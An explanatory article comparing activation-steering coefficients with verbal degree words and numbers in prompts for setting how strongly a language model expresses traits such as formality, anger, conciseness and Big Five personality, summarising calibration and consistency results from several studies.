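# Setting the strength of a trait in a language model: steering coefficients compared with words such as "slightly" and "extremely"

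## What a graded control has to do, and the two ways of building one

People who use language models often care how strongly a trait comes through as well as whether it appears, such as how formal a letter sounds or how firmly a chatbot keeps to its character. There are two common ways to set that strength without retraining the model. A user can put a word such as "slightly" or "extremely" in the prompt, the text that the model answers. Or a developer can shift the numbers the model computes as it generates text in a chosen direction, using a multiplier called the steering coefficient to set the size of the shift. Most evidence comparing the two comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and it may not hold for larger commercial systems.

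Someone might want three versions of an email asking a colleague to move a meeting: slightly, moderately and extremely formal. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats the formality of an email as a typical case of what it calls smooth control. With words, a user writes three prompts. The paper's template asks for a paragraph in a style named by a phrase, and the phrases for formality run from "extremely disrespectful" through "slightly formal" and "very formal" to "transcendent". With steering, a developer sends the same plain request three times and changes only the steering coefficient, say from 0.5 to 1 to 2. Neither method guarantees that the three emails will differ by equal steps, or at all.

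### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32. At every layer the model represents the token as a vector called its activation, here an ordered list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes something from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result back to it. Anything a developer adds to the residual stream halfway up the stack therefore stays in the sum that all the later layers take as input.

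Steering relies on the hypothesis that traits correspond to directions in the space of activations. To find the direction for formality, a developer runs formal texts and informal texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

This v is the steering vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, build theirs from 500 responses that show the trait and 500 that either show its opposite or come from an empty prompt, averaging over the tokens of each response first. When the model writes something new, the developer changes the residual stream at the same layer:

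h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector and α is the steering coefficient. At α = 0 nothing changes, a negative α pushes towards informality, and doubling α doubles the distance moved. The proportionality stops there, because the later layers transform the shifted vector in ways that are not proportional. Twice the push may bring twice the formality, or no more formality, or gibberish. (A variant takes its direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns many concept-like directions without labels, and may clamp the concept at a fixed value instead of adding to it.)

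### Why a coefficient needs a unit

If α = 10 makes one model's emails pleasantly formal, that number is of little use in another model, because the effect of adding a vector depends on how large the activation already is. The usual measure of size is the norm, the length of the vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average norms of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered, so they tried coefficients up to 1,000 in the Qwen model and only up to 10 in the Llama model. With a direction of length 1, a coefficient of 10 is 29% of the average norm in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen.

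Moving to another layer of the same model causes the same problem. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that norms grew exponentially with depth in every model tested, since each layer adds its output to the sum, and that the growth differed even within a model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that norms also grow with model size. Size is a poor guide across families, though, since the largest of the three models above has by far the smallest norm.

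Many researchers therefore state the strength as a fraction of the activation's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the rule

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

where ‖h‖ is the norm of the current activation and v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. An α of 0.1 then adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation, in any model and at any layer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) scales by the average norm at the layer instead of the norm at each token, and Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports a similar ratio beside each raw coefficient. An average is a sensible unit only if norms within a layer resemble one another. They mostly do: in eight models, according to *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the standard deviation of the norms in later layers was at most 14.6% of their mean.

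Another unit is the length of the steering vector itself. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), an experiment on a model that reads images as well as text, sets one step of α equal to the average difference between the activations for frightening scenes and those for neutral ones. At the steered layers, activation norms ran from about 244 to 391, and the lengths of the difference vectors from 33 to 59. A push of one full norm would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, large enough to produce degenerate text. So 1 is not a natural maximum for a coefficient expressed as a fraction of the norm.

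Both units measure how strongly the model is steered, but they don't measure how formal the resulting text is. Raj still had to choose layers and coefficients separately for each model.

### What "slightly" does

A verbal modifier is a word or phrase in the prompt that states a degree. The model has to interpret it like any other text, so its effect depends on what the model learned in training and on the rest of the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction to show a trait changes the activations. They took responses a model had written under the instruction, ran them through the model with and without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, under an instruction to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every steered token.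 An adverb and a coefficient may therefore produce equally formal emails through quite different internal changes.

Most people use words to set the strength of a trait. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes users who ask for "more concise" and then "not that concise" when a draft misses the degree they had in mind. Such words seem to have a fairly steady meaning for people. In a 1959 survey, the psychologist Norman Cliff found that adverbs like "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers on the adjective that follows.

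It is less clear whether they do so for a model. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial Anthropic model, that architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and required a number in reply. Tabach tested ten adverbs, with 30 runs each at the least random setting, and got only five distinct median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all had a median of 50% of working time, and "moderately" was lower, at 45%. Tabach suggests the model took "moderately" as a call for restraint. The strongest words reached 70%.

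The effect of the adverbs also depended on how much time the prompt said the architects already spent. When the starting figure was 0%, strong and weak adverbs produced answers about 40 percentage points apart; when it was 75%, all ten produced 80%. The test had one model choose numbers, with no human answers for comparison, and relied on Tabach's own ranking of the adverbs, so it cannot settle how "moderately formal" works in an email. It does show that a model can treat several adverbs as equivalent and that context can affect the answer more than the adverb does.

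### Six properties of a good control

A response curve plots the measured intensity of a trait against the requested level or the coefficient. Users can check most of what they want from a control by looking at this curve, and a control can meet some of those requirements while failing others.

A graded control needs range, which is the difference in intensity between its lowest and highest settings. A formality control has very little range if its top setting only turns "Hi" into "Hello". The control should also be monotonic, which means that a higher setting never gives a lower intensity. Its steps should be evenly spaced, so that each step up adds about as much formality as the one before.

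Calibration is stricter because it requires the measured intensity to match the level requested. Zhou and colleagues choose the lowest and highest target ratings, draw a straight line between them across ten levels, and take the average distance between that line and the ratings a model achieves. If a user asked for intensities of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and got 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the control would be monotonic and evenly spaced but off by an average of 1.2 points.

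A user also wants a setting to produce the same strength of the trait from one question to the next. If "moderately formal" gives a stiff email about a meeting and a casual one about an invoice, the average formality may be right even though neither email is. Zhou and colleagues measure this consistency with the standard deviation of the ratings at each setting.

The last property is coherence, which means the text must stay fluent and answer the question. Coherence needs its own measure, because an incoherent email that repeats "hereby" over and over may well still score as formal. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scores each answer separately for the trait, coherence and relevance.

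An invented example shows how easily one summary number hides a bad control. Five requested levels of formality give these intensities on a ten-point scale:

| Requested level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured intensity | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 9 |
| Evenly spaced over the same range | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Researchers often summarise such data with the Spearman rank correlation. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines it, one replaces every value by its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks:

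r = cov(rank X, rank Y) / (σ(rank X) · σ(rank Y))

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The result runs from −1 for perfectly reversed order to +1 for perfect order. In the example both rows of ranks read 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the correlation is exactly 1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) makes the general point that the coefficient can reach +1 even where the intervals between scores differ. Yet levels 2, 3 and 4 are all but identical here, 85% of the range sits in the last step, and the average distance from even spacing is 1.74 points. The Pearson correlation of the raw values, 0.79, at least hints at the trouble. Tabach's adverbs reached a Spearman correlation of 0.845, which sounds like a working scale, though four of the ten gave the same median answer.

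Poor spacing between levels is a less serious problem with coefficients than with adverbs, because a developer can try values in between. If the five levels were coefficients, the developer could test 4.2, 4.5 and 4.8 and relabel the levels, provided that the intensity climbs gradually between 4 and 5. English has no agreed word for a level 20% of the way from "very" to "extremely". However, relabelling doesn't help if the same setting gives different results on different questions.

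### Measuring intensity

All of this requires a way to measure how formal an email is. Human ratings come closest to what a user cares about, but they are slow to collect, and people may disagree about whether "somewhat" is more than "mildly". Most experiments therefore use a judge model, a language model that rates or compares another model's outputs.

Some judges give a score, and others give only a yes or no. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, had the model Gemma 3 12B label whether the trait was present in each one, and averaged the labels. That average measures how often the trait appears, not how strongly, because a slightly formal email and an extremely formal one would both be labeled yes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the average can also stay flat while the token probabilities are already changing, because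 words that are still improbable rarely appear in a sample.

Papers differ in how far they check their judges against people. *The Assistant Axis* used a judge of harmful answers that agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples, though deciding whether an answer is harmful is easier than placing it on a scale. Raj used a judge with a scale from 0 to 4 and did not validate it against human ratings.

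Comparisons are easier for a judge, which only has to pick the more formal of two emails, for example. The Elo system, used in chess, turns many of these choices into ratings, and a gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated text should win about 64% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues showed pairs of texts to human annotators, their choices matched the predicted rates closely when the ratings came from GPT-4's judgments, and less well when they came from the weaker GPT-3.5's. An Elo gap measures how reliably a judge can tell two texts apart, which may not match how different they seem to a reader.

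Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first, so *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) randomises the order. Its Elo ratings ranked the coefficients much as absolute scores had. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring format, but it could still depend on the judge, since the same model gave the absolute scores and compared the answers.

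A trait can also be scored by a formula, without a judge. Zhou and colleagues measure conciseness by counting words, which is exact, but an answer can also be short because half of it is missing. Automatic checks of coherence can also miss problems. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings at which the standard detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length, flagged no degenerate text even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

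Steering that shifts a model's choice between prepared answers may not have the same effect on its free writing. Raj chose coefficients by how far they shifted a model's probabilities between two prepared answers, then had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters write freely at those settings. For sycophancy, the judge's average score rose from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. For hallucination, the invention of facts, the score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

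## Ten requested levels of anger, formality and length: adverbs against steering on the same models

Zhou and colleagues published one of the first direct comparisons of degree words and steering in August 2024. They asked language models to answer questions at ten levels of a trait, set the level with phrases in one half of the experiment and steering coefficients in the other, and rated all the answers on the same scale. For most traits, the phrases produced intensities closer to the requested ones, but only after careful tuning. A plain list of adverbs did much worse. The models are also several generations old. The steering half used Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, all from 2023.

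### Five traits and ten levels

The experiment covered anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 300 questions for each trait, 1,500 in all, and each question had to have at least ten possible answers of different intensity. One anger question is about why someone used the speaker's belongings without permission, and answers could range from an apology to an outburst. The formality questions are mostly requests for information, such as how photosynthesis works.

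The researchers collected twenty candidate phrases per trait to set the level in words, prompting for descriptions of the trait on a scale from −9 to 10. For happiness, the phrases run from "despair" through "slightly happy" and "cheerful" to "nirvana", and for conciseness from "extremely redundant" to "cryptic". Many contain no adverb, so this half of the experiment tested a richer vocabulary than "slightly", "very" and "extremely". The prompt template also included an instruction to answer in three sentences.

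For steering, the researchers used representation engineering, a method that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. They took the steering direction from the model's activations on prompts that GPT-4 had written to evoke the trait. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't offer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers tested those two models only with phrases. They also tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 only with phrases.

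### Turning pairwise choices into a scale

The researchers measured conciseness by word count and the other four traits by Elo ratings built from GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers. To reduce comparisons, they first rated a library of 300 sentences thoroughly. GPT-4 then compared each new answer only with library sentences of similar rating, because comparing a calm sentence with a furious one provides little information. In a simulation, this approach needed as few as a third of the comparisons required by other ways of matching sentences.

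The resulting scale of anger starts at a rating of about 860, with sentences like "Let's work on this issue together." A level near the middle, at 1,431, has a proposal to "take a step back and reassess", and the next level, at 1,572, has "I'm quite upset about this." The top level, at 2,134, has "I won't tolerate this madness!" Neighbouring levels are about 140 points apart. By the Elo formula, GPT-4 should pick the angrier of two sentences one level apart about 69% of the time, so one level is a fairly subtle difference.

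Zhou and colleagues then scored each method on calibration error (the average distance from the ideal straight line), the spread of ratings at a single setting, and relevance (the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo classified as addressing the question).

### Choosing the best ten of twenty settings

The researchers did not assume that a phrase such as "mildly annoyed" would produce mild annoyance, or that equal steps in the coefficient would produce equal steps in the text. They tried about twenty candidate settings for each method on a separate set of questions and kept the sequence of ten with the lowest value of

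(calibration error + spread) / (range × relevance)

where the range is the distance between the lowest and highest target ratings. Dividing by relevance penalises settings that produce off-topic answers. The equal weight on error and spread has some support from people: when the researchers showed human raters pairs of plots and asked which one depicted the better control, the raters agreed with the formula up to 87% of the time, and agreement was highest when the weights were about equal.

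Because of this tuning, the results describe what each method can do after someone has measured twenty settings on the model in question. A person who types "slightly formal" into a chatbot has not done that. The limit of twenty probably also hurt steering's results more than those of the phrases, because it left little room to try intermediate coefficients.

### Phrases came closer to the requested levels

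The table gives the calibration error for the three models on which both methods ran, with phrases first and steering second. Lower is better.

| Trait | Mistral 7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.87 / 1.94 | 0.63 / 1.33 | 0.72 / 1.32 |
| Happiness | 1.07 / 1.18 | 0.42 / 1.52 | 0.32 / 1.68 |
| Formality | 1.33 / 1.86 | 1.08 / 2.06 | 1.24 / 1.90 |
| Understandability | 3.70 / 2.08 | 1.55 / 2.29 | 1.63 / 0.58 |
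| Conciseness | 1.30 / 1.26 | 1.11 / 1.40 | 1.30 / 1.39 |

Phrases had the lower error in 12 of the 15 pairs. Their advantage was largest for happiness in the two Llama models, where the error with steering was three to six times as large. Steering did better for understandability in Mistral 7B and Llama-2-13B. It also had a lower error for conciseness in Mistral 7B, but the difference is too small to mean much. Averaged over all 15 pairs, the error was 1.22 with phrases and 1.59 with steering.

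Zhou and colleagues give no unit for these errors in the main text or the appendix, and their formula adds up the ten distances, although the text describes an average. The numbers are far too small to be average distances in Elo points and make most sense as steps on the ten-level scale. On that reading, Llama-2-7B missed the requested anger by an average of 0.63 levels (about 90 Elo points) with phrases and 1.33 levels (about 190 points) with steering.

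If the setting had no effect and a model always wrote with the same middling intensity, its average distance from the line would be 2.5 levels. Steering for formality was only modestly better, with errors of 1.86 to 2.06. Phrases for understandability in Mistral 7B were worse, with an error of 3.70.

A high error can also come from a control whose steps are even but cover too little of the range. Ten equal steps that covered only the middle half of the range would give an error of 1.25, close to what steering scored for anger in the two Llama models. The results table has no separate measure of range or order, so we can't tell from it whether steering's steps were uneven or never reached the ends of the scale. The difference matters because a developer could relabel uneven steps, but pushing harder to reach the ends tends to damage the text.

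Phrases and steering kept answers on topic about equally often, with average relevance of 0.86 and 0.88 respectively, but the difference between the methods varied widely by model. Mistral 7B stayed on topic in 77% of its answers with phrases and 89% with steering, while for Llama-2-13B the figures were 93% and 84%. Steering's lowest error in the table, 0.58 for understandability in Llama-2-13B, came with a relevance of only 0.72, so more than a quarter of those answers did not address the question.

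The formula the researchers used to choose the settings combines all three measures, so it can also be used to compare the two methods. Phrases score higher in 10 of the 15 pairs. Steering scores higher for conciseness in all three models, and for formality and understandability in Mistral 7B. The researchers conclude only that prompting is almost as good as steering, if not somewhat better, and they recommend it mainly because it works without access to a model's internals.

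### Two answers at the same setting

Phrases also gave more consistent answers than steering for most traits, with a smaller spread in 11 of the 15 pairs. For happiness in Llama-2-7B, the spread was 1.03 with phrases and 2.10 with steering.

Even a spread of one level is large for someone who wants fine control. Suppose a model hits all ten levels exactly on average, and its ratings at each level follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one level. If a user asks for one answer at level 5 and another at level 6, the level 5 answer will be stronger about 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2.10 levels, this rises to about 37%. Some of the variation is probably noise in the Elo ratings, but much of it may come from the questions, since a complaint about a missing refund calls for more anger than a question about the weather.

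Conciseness was the main exception. The spread in the three models was 3.59, 3.62 and 2.68 with phrases, and 0.92, 0.76 and 0.90 with steering. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference. With a phrase such as "quite concise", the length may still depend on how much the question asks for. The template's request for three sentences may also have conflicted with phrases that called for long or very short answers.

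Llama-2-7B's steered answers were consistent in length and 97% of them were relevant, though the calibration error was slightly higher than with phrases. Llama-2-13B did less well, because a third of its steered answers didn't address the question. A developer who wants predictable length might still prefer steering on the smaller model. Length is also the only one of the five traits measured without GPT-4, so bias in GPT-4's ratings can't explain the consistent lengths.

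### One list of adverbs for every trait

The main comparison used different phrases for each trait and model. A single list that worked for all of them would be far more convenient, and Zhou and colleagues tested this too. They had GPT-4 suggest common adverbs of degree and settled on a scale of ten steps: "extremely not", "very not", "moderately not", "somewhat not", "a little bit not", "a little bit", "somewhat", "moderately", "very" and "extremely". Each prompt combined one step with the name of the trait.

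The fixed list did badly. The table shows the calibration error for the two models tested, first with the tuned phrases and then with the fixed list.

| Trait | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 / 1.00 | 1.50 / 2.02 |
| Happiness | 0.45 / 1.76 | 0.66 / 2.29 |
| Formality | 0.73 / 1.75 | 1.21 / 2.30 |
| Understandability | 0.69 / 2.01 | 0.70 / 1.84 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 / 7.17 | 0.73 / 3.07 |

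The error rose in every case and at least doubled for most traits. If the unit is one level, GPT-4's error of 7.17 for conciseness is larger than any set of answers within the intended range could produce, so many of its answers must have had lengths outside that range. The spread often changed much less, which means the adverbs produced answers that were about as consistent as before, but at the wrong levels. For formality in GPT-4, for example, the spread was 1.07 with the tuned phrases and 1.03 with the fixed list.

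Part of the gap comes from tuning. The researchers picked the ten trait-specific phrases from twenty because they scored well, but they used the fixed list unchanged. Some of its entries are also odd English, such as "a little bit not angry", and another list of adverbs might do better. Still, the errors for Llama-2-70B with the fixed list average 2.30, which is close to the 2.5 of a control that does nothing and higher than the average for tuned steering in the smaller models. The advantage of words over steering in the main experiment therefore may not hold for someone who uses ordinary adverbs without testing them. Zhou and colleagues did not run the fixed list on the models they steered, so there is no direct comparison.

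### Phrases that worked for one model failed in another

To test whether developers could tune the phrases once and reuse them across models, the researchers selected phrases for each model using the results of all the other models. The calibration error was higher than with the model's own phrases in 26 of 30 cases. For GPT-4, the average error over the five traits rose from 0.63 to 1.46.

The best phrase for producing the same level of formality differed widely between models. For level 3, which is casual, it was "highly inappropriate" in GPT-4 and "neutral" in Llama-2-70B. A phrase that gave a stronger result than its neighbour in one model sometimes gave a weaker one in another, so the ordinary meanings of two phrases can't settle which will have the stronger effect. Tabach found a similar reversal within Claude Haiku 4.5, where "moderately" produced a lower number than "slightly".

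On the three models where both methods ran, phrases selected on other models had a lower calibration error than steering tuned on the model itself in 10 of 15 pairs, with one tie. This comparison gives steering an advantage, because only the coefficients were tuned on the model being tested. The result therefore makes a somewhat stronger case for words than the main table does.

The same steering coefficient can also produce different strengths of expression in different traits and models. For this reason, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, measure a response curve before aiming for a numerical target. Developers have to test whichever method they choose on the model that will use it.

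### Larger models were not reliably better or worse

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that a larger model may control intensity less well. Their table doesn't support a simple trend in either direction. The text even cites a falling error as evidence for the claim, although a falling error would mean that larger models did better. These are the errors with tuned phrases for the three sizes of Llama 2:

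| Trait | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Happiness | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Formality | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Understandability | 1.55 | 1.63 | 0.70 |
| Conciseness | 1.11 | 1.30 | 0.73 |

The error doesn't fall steadily with model size for any trait, and it rises steadily only for anger. The largest model is worse than the smallest at anger, happiness and formality and better at the other two traits. Both models have an average error of 0.96.

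GPT-4 had the lowest average error of the six models, but both smaller Llama models were better calibrated for happiness, and Llama-2-70B was slightly better for conciseness. GPT-4's good results also call for some caution because it judged the pairs. A model that writes an angry reply and then judges which replies are angrier may apply the same idea of anger both times. The researchers mention this problem for the relevance scores, which came from GPT-4 Turbo, but it could also affect the intensity ratings.

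Some evidence suggests that judge models exaggerate the differences between methods. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared ways of making a model express emotion. The researchers themselves rated pairs of texts from different methods, such as a steering vector at a given coefficient and a prompt that called for high intensity. Their preferences broadly matched GPT-4o's, but with smaller margins between the methods. This is weak evidence because there were few raters and they had designed the study, but it suggests treating a small gap in judge scores as a tie.

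### Steering works best for broad targets

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) again compared prompts with steering, this time on newer models, in their benchmark paper *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* They varied how specific the target was, which they call granularity, but not how intense it should be. At the broadest level, the target might be to express enthusiasm. The middle level specifies a way of doing so, such as celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest specifies a particular word, such as "hooray".

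The benchmark has 72 targets across personality, sentiment and features of language. Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a plain prompt, a prompt with three worked examples, and three kinds of steering vector. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it expressed the target, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The researchers combined the three scores with the harmonic mean,

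H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which stays low if any one of the scores is low. Under this measure a model gets little credit for shouting "hooray" in answer to a question about taxes.

Prompting still scored higher than steering overall. In Gemma-2-9B, the plain prompt averaged 3.10. The best steering vector, trained on pairs of good and bad answers, averaged 2.56, and the ordinary difference-of-means vector averaged 1.98. The model without any control scored 0.81.

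Most of that gap came from the narrow targets. At the broadest level, averaged over the three domains, the difference-of-means vector scored 3.00 in Gemma-2-9B and the plain prompt scored 2.96. At the narrowest level, the scores were 0.09 and 3.12. A vector that makes text more enthusiastic in general does little to make a particular word appear, whereas a prompt can name the word. The trained vector narrowly beat the plain prompt on broad targets in all three models, but a prompt with three examples clearly beat the trained vector in Qwen and Llama.

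For broad personality targets, steering Gemma-2-9B with the difference of means made it express the trait more strongly than the plain prompt did (3.16 against 2.57), but also made it follow the instruction less well (3.28 against 3.83).

Xu and colleagues also varied the steering factor, their term for the coefficient, in Qwen-2.5-7B. A larger factor tended to make the target more visible in the text, but beyond a certain point it also damaged fluency and instruction following, so the combined score peaked at a moderate strength. This pattern was clearest for broad targets, where a well-chosen factor could beat prompting. For narrower targets, the gains were smaller and less regular. When they added up to sixteen worked examples to a prompt, most of the benefit for the broad and middle targets came from the first few.

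The best factor also varied by target. For the eight broad language targets in Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means worked best at factors between 3 and 8. For six of the eight narrow targets, the search found that 1 worked best, at the bottom of the scale, which fits the finding that stronger steering rarely helped with them. A moderate setting for one trait may therefore be too strong or too weak for another, even in the same model and layer.

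The benchmark is better evidence about how strongly each method can express a trait than about how well it can set intermediate levels. It used one tuned strength for each vector and no degree words in the prompts. A method could therefore do well on it even if it could only turn a trait off or fully on.

### Seven levels, with a number in the prompt

A newer test does compare graded levels, and this time a coefficient came out ahead of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues built an interface in which people adjust the tone of a text with sliders, and they needed to know whether a slider would work better than writing the level into the prompt. Their coefficient does not touch the activations. At each token, the system computes the probabilities of the next token twice, once with an instruction such as "be formal" in the prompt and once without it, and then scales the difference:

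log p(λ) = log p(without) + λ · [log p(with) − log p(without)]

At λ = 0 the instruction has no effect, and at λ = 1 it works as it would in an ordinary prompt. Larger values exaggerate its effect, and negative values push the model in the opposite direction. The method combines a verbal instruction with a numerical strength, so it falls between the two approaches Zhou and colleagues compared.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, 100 writing prompts and 35 style attributes, some alone and some in combination. For comparison, they requested each level from 1 to 7 with a number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". For their own method, they spread the seven levels evenly over values of λ from −10 to 10. A judge model rated the intensity of each text from 1 to 7, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings. Perfect control would give a slope of 1, with each requested level adding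 one point to the rating.

Both methods fell well short of that. The average slope was 0.31 with numbers in the prompt and 0.58 with steering coefficients. When the model had to control only one attribute, the slopes were 0.45 and 0.74, so going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the rating by about 2.7 points with numbers and 4.4 with coefficients, out of a possible 6.

A slope is a poor measure of how evenly an effect grows. The seven levels of λ were 3.33 apart, with level 4 at zero. The effect of the coefficient grew until about level 5, where λ was 3.33, and then levelled off, so levels 6 and 7 added little. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the slider in their finished system to values from 0 to 3. The slopes above describe the wider range, so they don't show how evenly the final slider works.

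The coefficient also failed for some traits. For friendliness, the slope was 0.34 with numbers and 0.10 with the coefficient. For generosity, the coefficient's slope was −0.08, so higher settings did nothing or slightly reduced generosity. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings of 126 texts (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the result for any single trait is weak evidence.

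This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it may seem to, because Zhou and colleagues chose their phrases after testing twenty on each model, while Zhang and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 7 without tuning them. Untuned adverbs also did badly in 2024. Neither study compared tuned phrases with a coefficient on the log-probabilities, or numbers in the prompt with a steering vector.

Twelve people then tried the slider system and ordinary prompting on the same kind of task, in which they had to reproduce a target text by prompting alone. On average they met 3.61 of four target preferences with the slider system and 3.31 with ordinary prompts. The system also had switches and menus for preferences such as format and audience, so the difference can't be attributed to the sliders alone, but 84% of the adjustments people made during the task were to a slider.

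## Nine levels of personality: adverbs in the prompt and coefficients on trait directions

Personality is a harder test of graded control than anger or length, because a trait such as extraversion should show in how a model handles many situations. Most researchers work with the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people. Extraversion is the tendency to be outgoing, energetic and assertive. Agreeableness covers kindness, trust and cooperation. Conscientiousness means being organised, self-disciplined and reliable. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, anger and low moods. Openness covers imagination, curiosity and an interest in new experiences.

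Researchers have given language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits. Adverbs, numbers and steering coefficients can all shift a model's answers in the intended direction. The model's free writing usually changes less and in a less orderly way, although one recent steering experiment found that it changed fairly evenly.

### Nine levels from three adverbs

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built nine levels of each trait from pairs of opposite adjectives and three adverbs. For extraversion, level 1 is "extremely introverted", level 2 is "very introverted", level 3 is "introverted" and level 4 is "a bit introverted". Level 5 is "neither introverted nor extraverted", and levels 6 to 9 run from "a bit extraverted" to "extremely extraverted".

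The full list has 104 adjectives, so each prompt describes a trait in several ways at once. The prompt tells the model to respond in a way that matches a description, which starts with a short biography with lines such as "I like to remodel homes". For level 7 of extraversion, the description continues "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." For level 4, it continues "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent, a bit timid" and so on to "a bit unadventurous".

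The model then rated the 300 statements of the IPIP-NEO, a standard personality questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each statement, the researchers took the rating to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer. They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. With 50 biographies at each of nine levels, they had 450 scores per trait for each of twelve models.

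The table shows seven of those models. The rank correlation is between the requested level and the score. The range is the difference between the median scores at levels 1 and 9, and can be at most 4. Both are averages over the five traits.

| Model | Rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | about 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 |
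| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 2.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 |

Models with similar rank correlations could have very different ranges of median scores. Mistral 7B Instruct put the levels of extraversion roughly in order, but its median score rose only from 2.32 at "extremely introverted" to 3.10 at "extremely extraverted". GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.97 for openness, but its median score at the highest level was 3.38, not far above the middle of the scale.

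Larger models generally covered a wider range of scores. In Flan-PaLMChilla, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, the medians at level 9 ran from 4.22 for openness to 4.78 for agreeableness. The paper's text gives the medians at level 1 as in the low 1.10s, but its table gives 1.15 for extraversion and between 1.37 and 1.59 for the other four traits. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the range shrank from 3.67 to 2.53 when the researchers set all five traits to extremes at once.

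These adverbs did much better than Zhou and colleagues' fixed list, which relied on phrases such as "extremely not". Using opposite adjectives instead of "not", and several adjectives per trait, may have helped. The measure was also easier, since the model only had to choose answers about itself. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The newest model in the experiments is GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results may understate what current models can do with the same adverbs.

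### How many of the nine levels are distinct?

Serapio-García and colleagues report that Flan-PaLMChilla's scores rose steadily with the requested level. However, their tables give medians only for levels 1 and 9, and neither these medians nor the rank correlations show whether scores for neighbouring levels bunched together.

If nine levels with 50 scores each never overlapped, the rank correlation would be about 0.99, not 1, because scores vary within a level. If levels 1 and 2 instead had identical distributions of scores, as did 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, the user would have only five distinct settings, but the correlation would still be about 0.96. That is as high as the average for Flan-PaLM 540B and almost as high as GPT-4o's.

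Some bunching would not be surprising, because four of the nine levels lie above the midpoint and the questionnaire offers only two answers there, "moderately accurate" and "very accurate". A model told that it is talkative, very talkative or extremely talkative could reasonably give the top answer to a statement about talking in all three cases. Averaging over many statements to get the final score can separate the levels again, but only if the adverbs change some of the answers.

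### Numbers instead of adverbs

Using numbers in a prompt instead of adverbs seems to avoid the problem of deciding what "very" means. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) gave models a prompt with a one-sentence description of each trait followed by a score, such as 70 out of 100 for extraversion. A longer version gave separate scores for 30 narrower qualities, such as warmth and self-discipline, and a third version combined the two.

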